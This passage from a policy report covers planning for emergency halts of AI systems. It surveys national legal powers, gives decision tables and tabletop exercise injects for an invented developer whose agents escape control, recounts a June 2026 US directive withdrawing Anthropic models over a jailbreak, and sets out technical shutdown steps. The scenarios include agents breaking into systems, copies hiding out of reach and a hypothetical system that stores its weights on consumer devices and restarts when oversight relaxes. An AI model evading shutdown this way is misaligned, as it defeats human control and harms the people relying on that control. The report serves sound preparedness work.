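Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to act promptly to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and to notify the authorities. The responsible agency can also require a temporary suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any of the national laws. These provisions still depend on a serious incident, so they may not help when officials only suspect a loss of control.

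China has planned for AI emergencies at a higher level than most countries. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang and colleagues. Technical guidelines from September 2025 divide generative AI incidents into four severity levels and cover preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. Planners elsewhere could adopt these levels and decide in advance which official may order a halt at each.

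China's binding AI rules mostly aim to control content. Regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Since July 2026, providers of chatbots that imitate people have had to limit or stop their service when they discover a major security threat. Neither rule was designed for an agent breaking into other companies' computers. The general Emergency Response Law may be more useful, since it lets governments restrict the use of equipment and close premises during accidents and disasters.

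### The United Kingdom

According to Perez, the United Kingdom had no binding AI statute in July 2026. Ministers would probably rely on Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows the government to make temporary emergency regulations. The King makes these regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow the government to take or destroy property, which seems broad enough to cover switching off servers in a British data centre.

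The government can make emergency regulations only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, the regulations are urgently needed, and existing law is too slow or too weak. A threat of serious damage to human welfare through the loss of energy, communications or health services can count as an emergency. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they last for at most 30 days unless the government makes new ones. The government did not use these powers even during the covid-19 pandemic, so few of the people involved will have any experience of them. An exercise could have lawyers draft the regulations under a time limit.

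The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might offer a simpler route. As introduced in November 2025, it would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let the technology secretary give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. Planners should check which provisions are in force and whether such a direction could require a data centre to stop a customer's work. Neither the bill nor the 2004 act would let a British minister switch off Alder's servers abroad.

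### Agency orders and court approval

Officials can order a halt faster if they do not need a judge's permission first. The standard American example is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. In March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause. The planes returned to service only after the agency had specified the repairs, in November 2020. The grounding took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. A halt order could similarly let Alder's agents finish a few tasks that would be dangerous to interrupt.

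An agency can also order a halt that is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that doing so was not contempt of court. By then, rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico. If Alder won a similar case, its customers might already have moved to a competitor.

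The alternative is to make the government go to court before ordering a halt. This would delay the halt, but an independent judge would examine the evidence before a company lost its business, which matters if officials are acting under political pressure.

Courts can sometimes act quickly. In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut issued an emergency order allowing the authorities to send a command that stopped the malicious software on Coreflood, a network of infected computers. A similar order might help with Alder's last 100 copies, but investigators would first have to find them and have a technical way to stop them.

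The harder problem is the standard of proof. American courts do not normally grant a preliminary injunction when irreparable harm is merely possible. In the earlier worked example, a halt was justified if the probability of disaster exceeded 4%, but a judge would probably refuse to order one on that figure. Many of the powers that officials can use without a court also require too much certainty. An official who believes there is a 5% chance of disaster can hardly declare that harm is imminent, as Korean law requires, or that an incident has occurred, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require. If officials wait until they can, a halt may prevent much less harm.

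The best arrangement is probably for an agency to issue a short order on modest evidence and for a judge to decide whether to extend it. Perez recommends that each order state its reasons, expire soon unless officials show again that it is necessary, and specify the conditions for a restart. A limit of 72 hours would give Alder's lawyers time to prepare and the government time to search for the remaining copies. Even a three-day shutdown could cost a great deal, so weak evidence should justify only the two-hour pause on new agents.

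Planners can compare the two approaches by playing the same hour twice, once with a retired judge available. Evaluators would record how long each order took and whether the judge noticed anything the officials missed. Planners should include the false-alarm version of the scenario, where a judge is most likely to be useful.

The following table gives the main powers that a script could use.

| Law | Power | Holder | Target | Trigger | Speed |
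|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, backed by fines | European Commission | The model's availability in the EU | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | No emergency timetable |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Duty to suspend use | The deployer | Its own use of a high-risk system | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk | Potentially within minutes, once the deployer decides |
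| US Federal Power Act, section 215A | Emergency orders | Energy secretary, after a written declaration by the president | Owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure | A grid security emergency | No prior hearing; up to 15 days, renewable |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (not law) | Order to suspend or shut down a system | Homeland security secretary | A large developer's AI system | A determination that a covered incident has occurred | As soon as practicable; an appeal to the secretary does not delay it |
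| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Request for an emergency shutdown, binding without good cause to refuse | Head of any central agency | A running AI system or service | Imminent harm to life or body | No fixed deadline |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | Order for temporary suspension or recall | The responsible state agency | An AI system | A serious incident | When necessary; no fixed deadline |
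| China's generative AI rules, Article 21 | Order to suspend a service | The relevant regulators | A generative AI service | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Usually after warnings and a correction period |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | Emergency regulations | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Activities and property in the UK | An actual or approaching emergency that existing law cannot handle | Possibly the same day; Parliament votes within seven days |

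## The decisions ministers and regulators would face

In the invented Alder case, officials start with three unconfirmed reports and, at best, an awkward legal power to act on them. They then have seven decisions to make, and agency staff can settle parts of each without waiting for a minister. The table proposes a division of these decisions between staff and ministers for planners to test.

| Decision | What an agency or regulator can settle | What needs a minister or head of government |
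|---|---|---|
| Is this an AI emergency? | The first severity rating; a request that Alder keep its logs | A dispute between agencies about the rating |
| Who leads? | The technical lead | The lead minister |
| Ask or order? | A voluntary request | An order that the company opposes |
| How wide should the halt be? | Steps that Alder can take alone | Switching off cloud machines; for networks or power, the head of government |
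| What to tell the public and markets? | Advice to affected customers | The first national statement |
| Whom to call abroad? | Calls to counterpart agencies | A request that another country switch off machines; any contact with a rival state |
| When to restart? | Tests and technical conditions | Restart after a wide or disputed halt; any longer stop to development |

The US government faced most of these decisions in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

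### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from both because it feared attackers could *jailbreak* them, or get around their safeguards.

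The worry in this case was about what people might do with a model, and there had been no loss of control. The case is still the best available evidence of how a government and a developer behave when a halt is urgent and they disagree about the facts.

The sequence below, in US Eastern Time, comes from Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and two Anthropic posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

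| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable; at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning |
| 12 June, early | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down |
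| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic received the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lost access |
| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff held talks with officials in Washington, which ended without agreement |
| 26 June | The government allowed a limited group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned to users worldwide |

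Accounts of the warning differ. A source at Anthropic reported the 90-minute deadline and said the government gave no details of the threat. Digital Today, citing Politico, says officials first asked the company to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours. Both accounts could be true if an informal request came before the ultimatum. In an exercise, an evaluator should write down who asked for what on each call, because participants may remember it differently afterwards.

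Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access counts as an export even inside the United States, and the standard applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

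The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It later tested weaker models on the same material and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

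Officials argued that models as capable as Mythos were in a different category from others on the market. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also reports officials' claim that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

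Anthropic's test results make it hard to argue that this jailbreak alone justified the withdrawal, though the company had an obvious interest in those results. Officials may have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out. The same report says that Anthropic had lost officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users. If a government has several reasons for a halt, it should tell the company which of them a technical fix would resolve, so that engineers don't spend days on the wrong problem.

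### Is this an AI emergency?

When the first three reports about Alder arrive, officials can log them and watch for more, treat the incident as an ordinary cyberattack, or call it an AI emergency and bring in ministers.

The United States rates cyber incidents from 0 to 5. The descriptions below follow *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews). The Alder examples and the last column are suggestions for the script.

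| Level | Meaning | Example in the Alder case | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | One unusual cloud bill | Whether to investigate |
| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | Agents open unwanted accounts at one firm | Whether to call Alder |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | Two reports seem to concern the same agents | Whether to ask for a pause |
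| 3, orange | Measurable impact expected | Agents break into several companies | Whether to order a halt |
| 4, red | Significant consequences expected | Agents reach a power company's control systems | Whether to switch off cloud machines |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives | Agents are disrupting power in several regions | Whether to shut down networks or electricity |

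The presidential directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (White House, 2016) is the basis for federal coordination of cyber incidents. Under CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), the agencies in the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee, agree on an incident's severity level. If they cannot agree, the National Security Council decides. The draft plan applies to incidents at level 2 or above, and those at level 3 or above count as significant.

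The severity scale could delay a halt. If the probability that Alder has lost control is 5.7%, as in one version of the earlier example, officials could honestly choose level 2 because serious harm is possible but not expected, even though a halt is worthwhile above 4%. The agencies should therefore use the rating to decide whom to wake and judge the case for a halt separately. The draft leaves some room for this because any two agencies in the group can agree to set up the federal coordination group, and severity is only one factor in their decision.

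Britain sorts cyber incidents into six categories, with category 1 the most serious. Wired-Gov's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* defines category 1 as a cyberattack that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. In a category 1 incident, ministers lead the response through COBR, the government's central crisis committee, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) coordinates the technical work. The first reports about Alder would fall well short of that definition. A British exercise should test whether the NCSC would take them to ministers anyway.

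Neither scale measures how hard an AI system would be to stop. Since the June dispute, Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. The proposed score is based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A similar score for loss of control might cover what the agents can access, whether they resist correction, and how many copies are out of reach. Officials could use it alongside the existing severity level, so they would not have to learn a new system during a crisis.

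The agents keep working while officials debate how to classify the incident, but a premature declaration can also do harm, especially if it leaks and the alarm turns out to be false. The cyber agency will probably want another hour to check the victim's records, while the intelligence service may press for action without saying why it trusts its source. To force a choice, a controller can send the duty officer an incident form with the severity box empty and a note that the national security adviser will read it in 15 minutes.

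### Who leads?

Under the US draft, CISA helps victims protect their systems, the FBI and Justice Department lead the investigation, and the intelligence director's office provides support. A private company affected by an incident normally runs its own response. This works for the company that Alder's agents broke into, but Alder is the source of the problem. The draft does not say which agency should make a developer stop its product.

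By June 2026, Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-powered cyberattacks threatened the financial system. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive because his department controls exports. The national cyber director and the president's chief of staff also joined an emergency meeting, according to Digital Today. Involving that many senior people can speed up a decision, but a company may struggle to tell which of them can agree to a compromise.

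The players could put the cyber agency or the department with the legal power in charge, or run the response from the White House. The best choice is probably one minister who can sign an order, with a technical lead from the cyber agency who speaks to Alder's engineers. COBR already provides something like this, although the technology secretary and the home secretary might both expect to chair it. In the United States, the department with the best legal power may know little about AI, so its secretary would depend heavily on the technical lead.

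If nobody decides who negotiates with Alder for the government, three agencies may call the same few engineers, who then have less time to stop the model. A useful inject is an email in which Alder's lawyer asks all three agencies for the name of one official who can negotiate, and says Alder will take no more calls until it has an answer. If two agencies reply with different names, the players have to ask a minister to choose.

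### Ask or order?

By now, officials should know whether Alder accepts that something is wrong and how quickly it can act. A request is quicker to make than an order and lets the engineers choose the least harmful method, but it gives the company time to argue. The June directive took longer to arrive than the first request, but Anthropic withdrew both models within about five hours of receiving it.

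Anthropic objected on principle as well as on commercial grounds. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent and fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. It warned that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop. The commentator thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, dismissed the evidence of a jailbreak but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down. On this view, a government that asserts an emergency deserves some deference at first but must justify itself afterwards.

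It is sensible for companies to comply with a short halt before judging the evidence for it. They cannot easily judge secret evidence in an hour, and they can recover from a brief outage more easily than the public can recover from a disaster. But this rule depends on officials following up with evidence. If officials repeatedly cite emergencies that they never explain, companies will have good reason to refuse.

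The government should probably send Alder a request with a short deadline and have an order ready in case Alder misses it. The request should include the evidence, or at least the account names and times Alder needs to search its logs. Some British ministers may have little power to make Alder comply. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, which concluded that the UK government lacked the powers it needed to intervene in an AI crisis.

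Ministers responsible for business will tend to favour a request, while security officials will tend to prefer an order. They may also disagree about how an order would affect other companies. One person familiar with the June case told Axios that the directive amounted to a licensing regime and that companies would now be afraid to defy the White House. That fear might make the next developer obey faster, but it might also discourage it from reporting its own problems.

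In the inject, Alder should agree to stop but ask for a delay until the next morning so that it can warn hospitals. An outright refusal would make the choice too easy. In the earlier example, a six-hour delay meant that a halt could prevent only 30% of the damage instead of half. The players could accept the delay, refuse it, or order an immediate halt that exempts the hospitals and so leaves some copies running.

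### How wide should the halt be?

Each of Gruetzemacher's three classes of response includes different measures for accidental and adversarial loss of control. The last column shows how the classes apply to the Alder case.

| Class | Circuit breakers for an accident | Escalation against an adversarial system | Alder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no disruption to infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human approval of actions | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the runaway one | Alder pauses new agents or closes its own service, stopping 700 copies |
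| 1: substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response | Two cloud companies switch off the machines that hold another 200 copies |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic damage | The government cuts off whole regions in the hope of stopping the last 100 copies |

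A circuit breaker trips without anyone's permission, the way a nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when a reading passes a safety limit. If the breaker itself fails, Gruetzemacher wants the system to disconnect by default. Each step of escalation needs authorisation from more senior people than the last, and responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that relaxing it is safe.

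Agencies and companies could handle class 0, and ministers could decide on class 1. Class 2 needs a head of government's decision and very strong evidence, because the shutdown itself could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers at this level, since a false alarm would be disastrous.

He also proposes that an incident's damage should be at least comparable to the damage from the measure used against it. This helps to rule out cutting a region's power over a few stolen passwords. But officials have to act on expected damage, so they also need to know how likely the harm is and what share of it the halt would prevent. A regional blackout might not stop the last 100 copies if they are running elsewhere.

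Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversarial case. Officials can partly avoid the problem by letting Alder's circuit breaker trip at once, as they would for an accident, but requiring a named official to approve the reset, in case the system is adapting to them. If the failure was accidental, they lose a few hours of service by waiting for approval.

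There is a good argument for taking broad action early. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has begun to operate independently but has not yet spread or built up backups. Officials who take one cautious step at a time could miss that period. But a class 1 measure works only if the system depends on machines the authorities can reach. Before switching off the two clouds, ministers should ask how many more copies this would stop and whether any of those copies could already have moved.

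They should also ask Alder which halts it can technically carry out. In June, the government sought to cut off foreign nationals, but Anthropic could reliably do so only by cutting off everybody. Alder might similarly have to stop every agent in order to stop those with access to cloud computing.

The inject can come from a cloud company that cannot separate Alder's model from the rest of a data hall. The company will switch off the whole hall if the minister confirms the order by phone within 20 minutes, and otherwise do nothing. The business department will point to the cloud companies' other customers, and security officials will point to the 200 copies of the model still running.

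### What to tell the public and markets

Officials may know that the model is stopping before they know why it misbehaved. They can say nothing, warn the most affected customers first, issue a short statement, or publish the evidence. In June, Anthropic itself announced the suspension, apologised to customers and called the directive a misunderstanding. Axios was the first to report the government's letter. The public therefore heard a detailed case against the halt before it heard one in favour.

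Under the US draft, government agencies and the affected companies should try to give consistent messages. They may not manage this if Alder thinks the halt is wrong. They would do better to agree on a few facts, such as which services have stopped and when the next update will come, and let each side explain its own view of the evidence.

Silence also helps criminals. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that scammers would exploit outages by ringing people and pretending to be their bank. After an AI halt, they might offer to restore access in return for a password. The first statement should tell customers that nobody will ring to ask for their password.

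The directive reached Anthropic on a Friday evening, after US stock markets had closed, and Anthropic was still privately owned, so it had no publicly traded shares. If Alder is a listed company and the order comes at 11 am, its share price could collapse on a rumour, and everyone in the crisis meeting would hold valuable inside information. Officials could ask the exchange to suspend trading in Alder's shares for an hour, which would be better than leaving a dangerous model running until the market closes.

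Press officers will probably want to make a statement early, while investigators may fear that an agent with web access would read it. The investigators are right to worry about revealing operational details, but the agents will notice a shutdown whether or not it is announced. In the inject, a reporter calls with a copy of the halt order and says the story will appear in 20 minutes. The players have to produce a statement of no more than 60 words before then.

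### Whom to call abroad

The June controls covered allies as well as hostile states, and foreign governments argued for days about the consequences. On 17 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and President Trump attended the same roundtable at the G7 summit in France. Amodei reportedly urged those present to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

Officials would have to decide whether to call allies before Alder's halt, at the same time or afterwards, because some of the 200 copies on rented machines may be abroad and customers everywhere would lose Alder's own service. Calling first gives allies time to prepare but risks a leak. Gruetzemacher accepts that no country can manage a widely distributed incident without either getting other countries' help or violating their sovereignty.

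The US draft gives CISA, the State Department, the Justice Department and FBI, and the intelligence director's office roles in coordinating with foreign partners. It makes sense for cyber agencies to make the first calls to counterparts they already know and send them technical details. But a minister would have to ask another government to shut down machines, and a head of government would have to decide whether to call a rival such as China. The officials in RAND's exercise wanted Chinese help against rogue agents but feared being wrong about who was responsible.

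Political support for such calls may be growing. On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). An official making a request at night would still need a phone number and an agreed form for the request.

If a copy of the model is running in an ally's data centre and only the ally can switch it off, the copy keeps running until the ally is told. The intelligence service may still object to sharing its report. In the inject, an allied health minister rings to say that hospitals have lost access to Alder's model and asks whether this is a cyberattack. The players have to answer without knowing whether their own intelligence service has cleared anything for release. If they say it was a deliberate halt, the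 minister asks why nobody called earlier.

### When to restart

By this stage, officials should have Alder's explanation of the fault, a proposed fix and some test results. They can reopen the whole service, reopen it in stages or keep it closed. Every extra day of closure costs customers money and leads some of them to switch to competitors, whose models may be no safer.

The June restart happened in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first allowed over 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed closed for four more days, although it had stronger safeguards. That order makes sense when officials fear misuse, because they can begin with users they trust.

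Alder's stages should limit what the agents can do, because an uncontrollable model is no safer when a trustworthy customer uses it. The first copies might have no tools, the next could read files but not change them, and a third group could act only after a person approved each step. Gruetzemacher likewise suggests returning systems to a diagnostic "safe mode" until responders have verified that the threat is gone.

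Anthropic also changed its safeguards before the public restart. A new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Even so, Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what the company had needed to do to satisfy the government. Players should write down the restart conditions when they order the halt, even if they have to revise them later.

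This would also limit bargaining over other matters, since a company losing customers every day might agree to almost anything. As the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models, dedicated research teams and computing power. These may be good ideas, and some continued earlier cooperation, but they had little to do with the jailbreak.

Testing would be harder for Alder than it was for Anthropic, which had to block one known technique. Alder would have to show that a model was no longer disposed to evade control, or at least no longer attempted it. Gruetzemacher imagines an adversarial system that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices and leaves a program running to monitor the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program restarts the system. This scenario is speculative, and few incidents are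 likely to be so elaborate, but it is a good reason to keep searching for copies after the visible ones have stopped.

Officials would have to decide whether Alder can restart its service before the last 100 copies are found. The service might never reopen if they insist on finding every copy first, but ignoring the missing copies could lead them to mistake an old copy for a repaired one. A reasonable compromise would let Alder restart with a changed model whose copies investigators can recognise, while the search for the old version continues.

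### Fixing the fault or slowing development

Anthropic and the government both treated the June halt as temporary, ending once they had dealt with the security concern, and officials told the company this during the talks. Ending a halt when the concern is resolved gives a developer a strong reason to cooperate and keeps an emergency power from turning into general control of the industry.

Others might want a halt to begin a longer stop to the development of more capable models. Perez describes two recent initiatives that could strengthen their case. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checkpoints as capabilities grow, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan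 the same day. Perez presents both as proposals about the pace of development that leave open how to stop a system already in operation.

If Alder used common training methods, a real loss of control might point to the same fault in other developers' models, and patching one behaviour would give little assurance about other behaviours. Governments might also find it much easier to agree on limits in the week after a serious incident than a year later.

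A single failure may have a local cause, such as a careless test or a stolen password. Stopping every developer on that evidence would impose large costs on companies that had done nothing wrong, and competitors in other countries might carry on. It could also make the next halt harder, because a developer that expects a two-day suspension to become an indefinite ban has a strong reason to hide its first warning signs.

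Ministers should therefore decide on Alder's restart separately from any longer stop to development. The restart should depend on the fault, its likely cause and the safety of related models that share it. OpenAI had to shut down a whole family of research models in July, so checking only one model would be too narrow. A longer stop needs its own evidence, legal basis and end date. Perez argues that systems will fail and need stopping whatever pace governments choose, so a slowdown would not remove the need for a restart procedure.

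In an awkward middle case, Alder's repaired model passes every test, but neither the company nor the government's evaluators can explain why the original misbehaved. Someone who thinks a halt should end with the fault would say Alder has met the conditions, while someone who favours a longer stop would say nobody knows whether the fault has gone. Planners should use this case as the final inject. Alder asks to reopen at 6 pm, the evaluators report that they cannot identify the cause, and a cabinet colleague proposes extending the halt to every comparable model. The minister has to give Alder an answer and decide whether to consider the colleague's proposal in the same meeting.

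## How AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers would carry out the halt

Once a minister has decided on a halt, engineers at several companies have to carry it out. Perez lists six places where a running agent system can be interrupted, usually controlled by different firms. One is the server that runs the *agent program*, the software that connects the model to its tools. The agent program and the model often run on different companies' machines.

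| Site | Who usually controls it | What they can do | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer | Stop it producing new output | Tools may still carry out instructions it has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools | The customer that deployed the agent | Cut off its access to email, payments or code | The program may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the agent program | The customer or its cloud company | Shut the server down | Somebody can start the program elsewhere, and the model still serves everyone else |
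| The servers running the model | The developer, or whoever hosts a customer's copy | Stop the model answering requests | The agent program, with requests to tools already under way |
| The chips | A chipmaker or regulator | Refuse to supply more chips | Chips already sold |
| The power supply | The data centre or the utility | Cut the electricity | Copies in other buildings |

A halt at any of these sites does not undo what the agents have already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, making payments or altering records. Perez notes that the OpenAI incident in July revealed another place to apply a halt, the shared software store that the agents had turned into a message board. Closing such a channel would stop agents from coordinating but leave them running.

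### Checking the order

A company first has to establish that the order is genuine. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator rights. A tired engineer could make a similar mistake, and a forged halt order would be an easy way to take a company's service offline.

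The simplest safeguard against a forged halt order is for agencies and companies to exchange telephone numbers in advance, and for the company to call the agency back before it acts. The company's engineer also needs to know whether the caller has the authority to order that particular step. A capable model may interfere with attempts to stop it, so people should verify the order and carry it out through systems the model cannot reach. To test these safeguards, an exercise controller could send the invented company Alder a forged order an hour before the real one.

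### What the developer can do

Alder can stop its own 700 copies in two ways. The quicker one uses the gateway, the software that passes customers' requests to the model. An engineer sets the gateway to reject every request for that model and cancels the replies in progress. The servers stay on with the weights loaded, so Alder can reverse the step within minutes.

The more thorough method is to end the processes that run the model, which clears the weights from the chips' memory. Large services typically use scheduling software that replaces any copy of the model that fails. An engineer who ends 700 processes without first setting the required number of copies to zero may therefore see 700 new ones start.

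To stop only particular customers, Alder can revoke their *API keys*, the codes their software uses to identify itself. Some systems exchange a key for a temporary pass that works until it expires, even if the key has been revoked, so the engineer has to cancel those passes too.

Before it starts, Alder needs to know which products and test systems use the same weights, which customers hold their own copies, and which tasks are waiting in a queue. The first check matters because OpenAI overlooked one version of its research models in July. If nobody clears the queue, the agents may resume where they left off when the service restarts.

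Alder's staff should suspend automatic log deletion and copy the logs to storage that the agents cannot change. This need not delay the halt, because they can do it while the gateway is rejecting requests. Ending a process erases its memory, so investigators may want to freeze a few copies of the agents first.

An abrupt stop can also interrupt work at a bad moment. An agent moving a company's files might have deleted the originals before checking the new copies. Engineers can avoid this by *draining* the service, which means accepting no new tasks and letting current ones finish, but a suspect model then keeps working until its longest task ends. A reasonable compromise is to allow ten minutes and then cut off any tasks still running.

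The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt in a "safe state", but Perez points out that it doesn't define the term. Whether a halted agent is in a safe state depends on which site someone stopped and what they preserved.

### What developers have promised

Developers' published safety frameworks mostly concern whether to build or release a model. Perez examined those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with a more general standard from Microsoft, and found that none requires the company to build in the ability to halt a running model.

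| Framework | What it says about stopping |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | In two of three scenarios about competitors, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | The company will withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, a judgement it makes before deployment |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI will halt further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards |
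| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, 2022 | Teams must describe how they would roll a system back and turn features off; discontinuing an unfit system is one of several options |

A promise to halt development can still allow some development to continue. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but Perez notes that development continued.

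Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models go somewhat further by committing to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. But each company decides for itself whether the risks are unacceptable, and it could withdraw a model from the market without stopping every copy within the hour.

Developers may be able to stop their models even though their frameworks do not cover it. Anthropic took two models offline within about five hours of the June directive, although its policy does not address doing so. Developers may also have unpublished internal procedures. But the June case tested only Anthropic's own control over access, with several hours' warning and senior staff already involved. An exercise could test a halt ordered at 3 am, when the person on duty has never shut down a whole service.

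Microsoft's standard requires teams to state how long a rollback or feature shutdown takes to reach every endpoint (each place where customers connect to the system). This is the most useful detail for planners, who should ask each developer for the same figure and use it in the script.

### Tools and the agent program

Alder's customers control what their agents can access. A customer can revoke an agent's *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys it uses to open a mailbox, make a payment or change code. This works even if the model keeps producing instructions, because the model can act only through a program that has access. Perez considers it an advantage that this program is conventional software, which people can stop by conventional means.

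Finding every credential the agent can use is difficult. A customer may know about the five it issued but not about an account the agent opened itself. If the agent loses one means of access, its program may automatically try another. The company whose systems the agent is accessing can help by blocking the agent's accounts, much as Hugging Face did when it replaced stolen credentials.

The customer can also shut down the server running the agent program. It should first disable any timer or recovery tool that would restart the program, and record which tasks were unfinished. Without that record, an employee might repeat a payment the agent had already made, or assume the agent had placed an order when it had not.

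A sensible sequence would be for customers to cut off the tools first and then stop the program, while Alder closes the model. If the model were stopped first, any remaining instructions would still run, but they are harmless once the tools are cut off. None of the laws in Perez's survey specifies an order. Many customers will be asleep, so Alder shouldn't wait for them.

### What a cloud company can see and stop

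A cloud company that offers Alder's model through its own AI services knows which accounts use the model and can close that product as Alder would. But when customers rent servers and manage them themselves, the company has the same limited view as the providers in Cyber Storm IX.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. It lists suspending cloud accounts and checking billing records among the methods companies can use now. Billing records show the type of chip, the hours of use and the network capacity, and providers may also have data on power consumption. Providers can use this information to identify heavy AI work, but not to tell whether the model is Alder's or a competitor's.

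A halt requires recognising one particular model that has finished training and is answering requests. Software that classifies the work on a server does not yet solve that problem. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but that is an easier task. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

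The quickest solution is probably for Alder to name the customers that hold its weights. Suppose the two cloud companies in the invented case have 10,000 suitable servers between them, and each of the 200 copies runs on one server. If Alder lists 25 customers, who rent 600 servers in total, the cloud companies can stop all 200 copies by isolating 600 servers instead of 10,000, though 400 of the 600 are doing something else. If the customers answer the phone and identify the right machines, no other servers need to be stopped.

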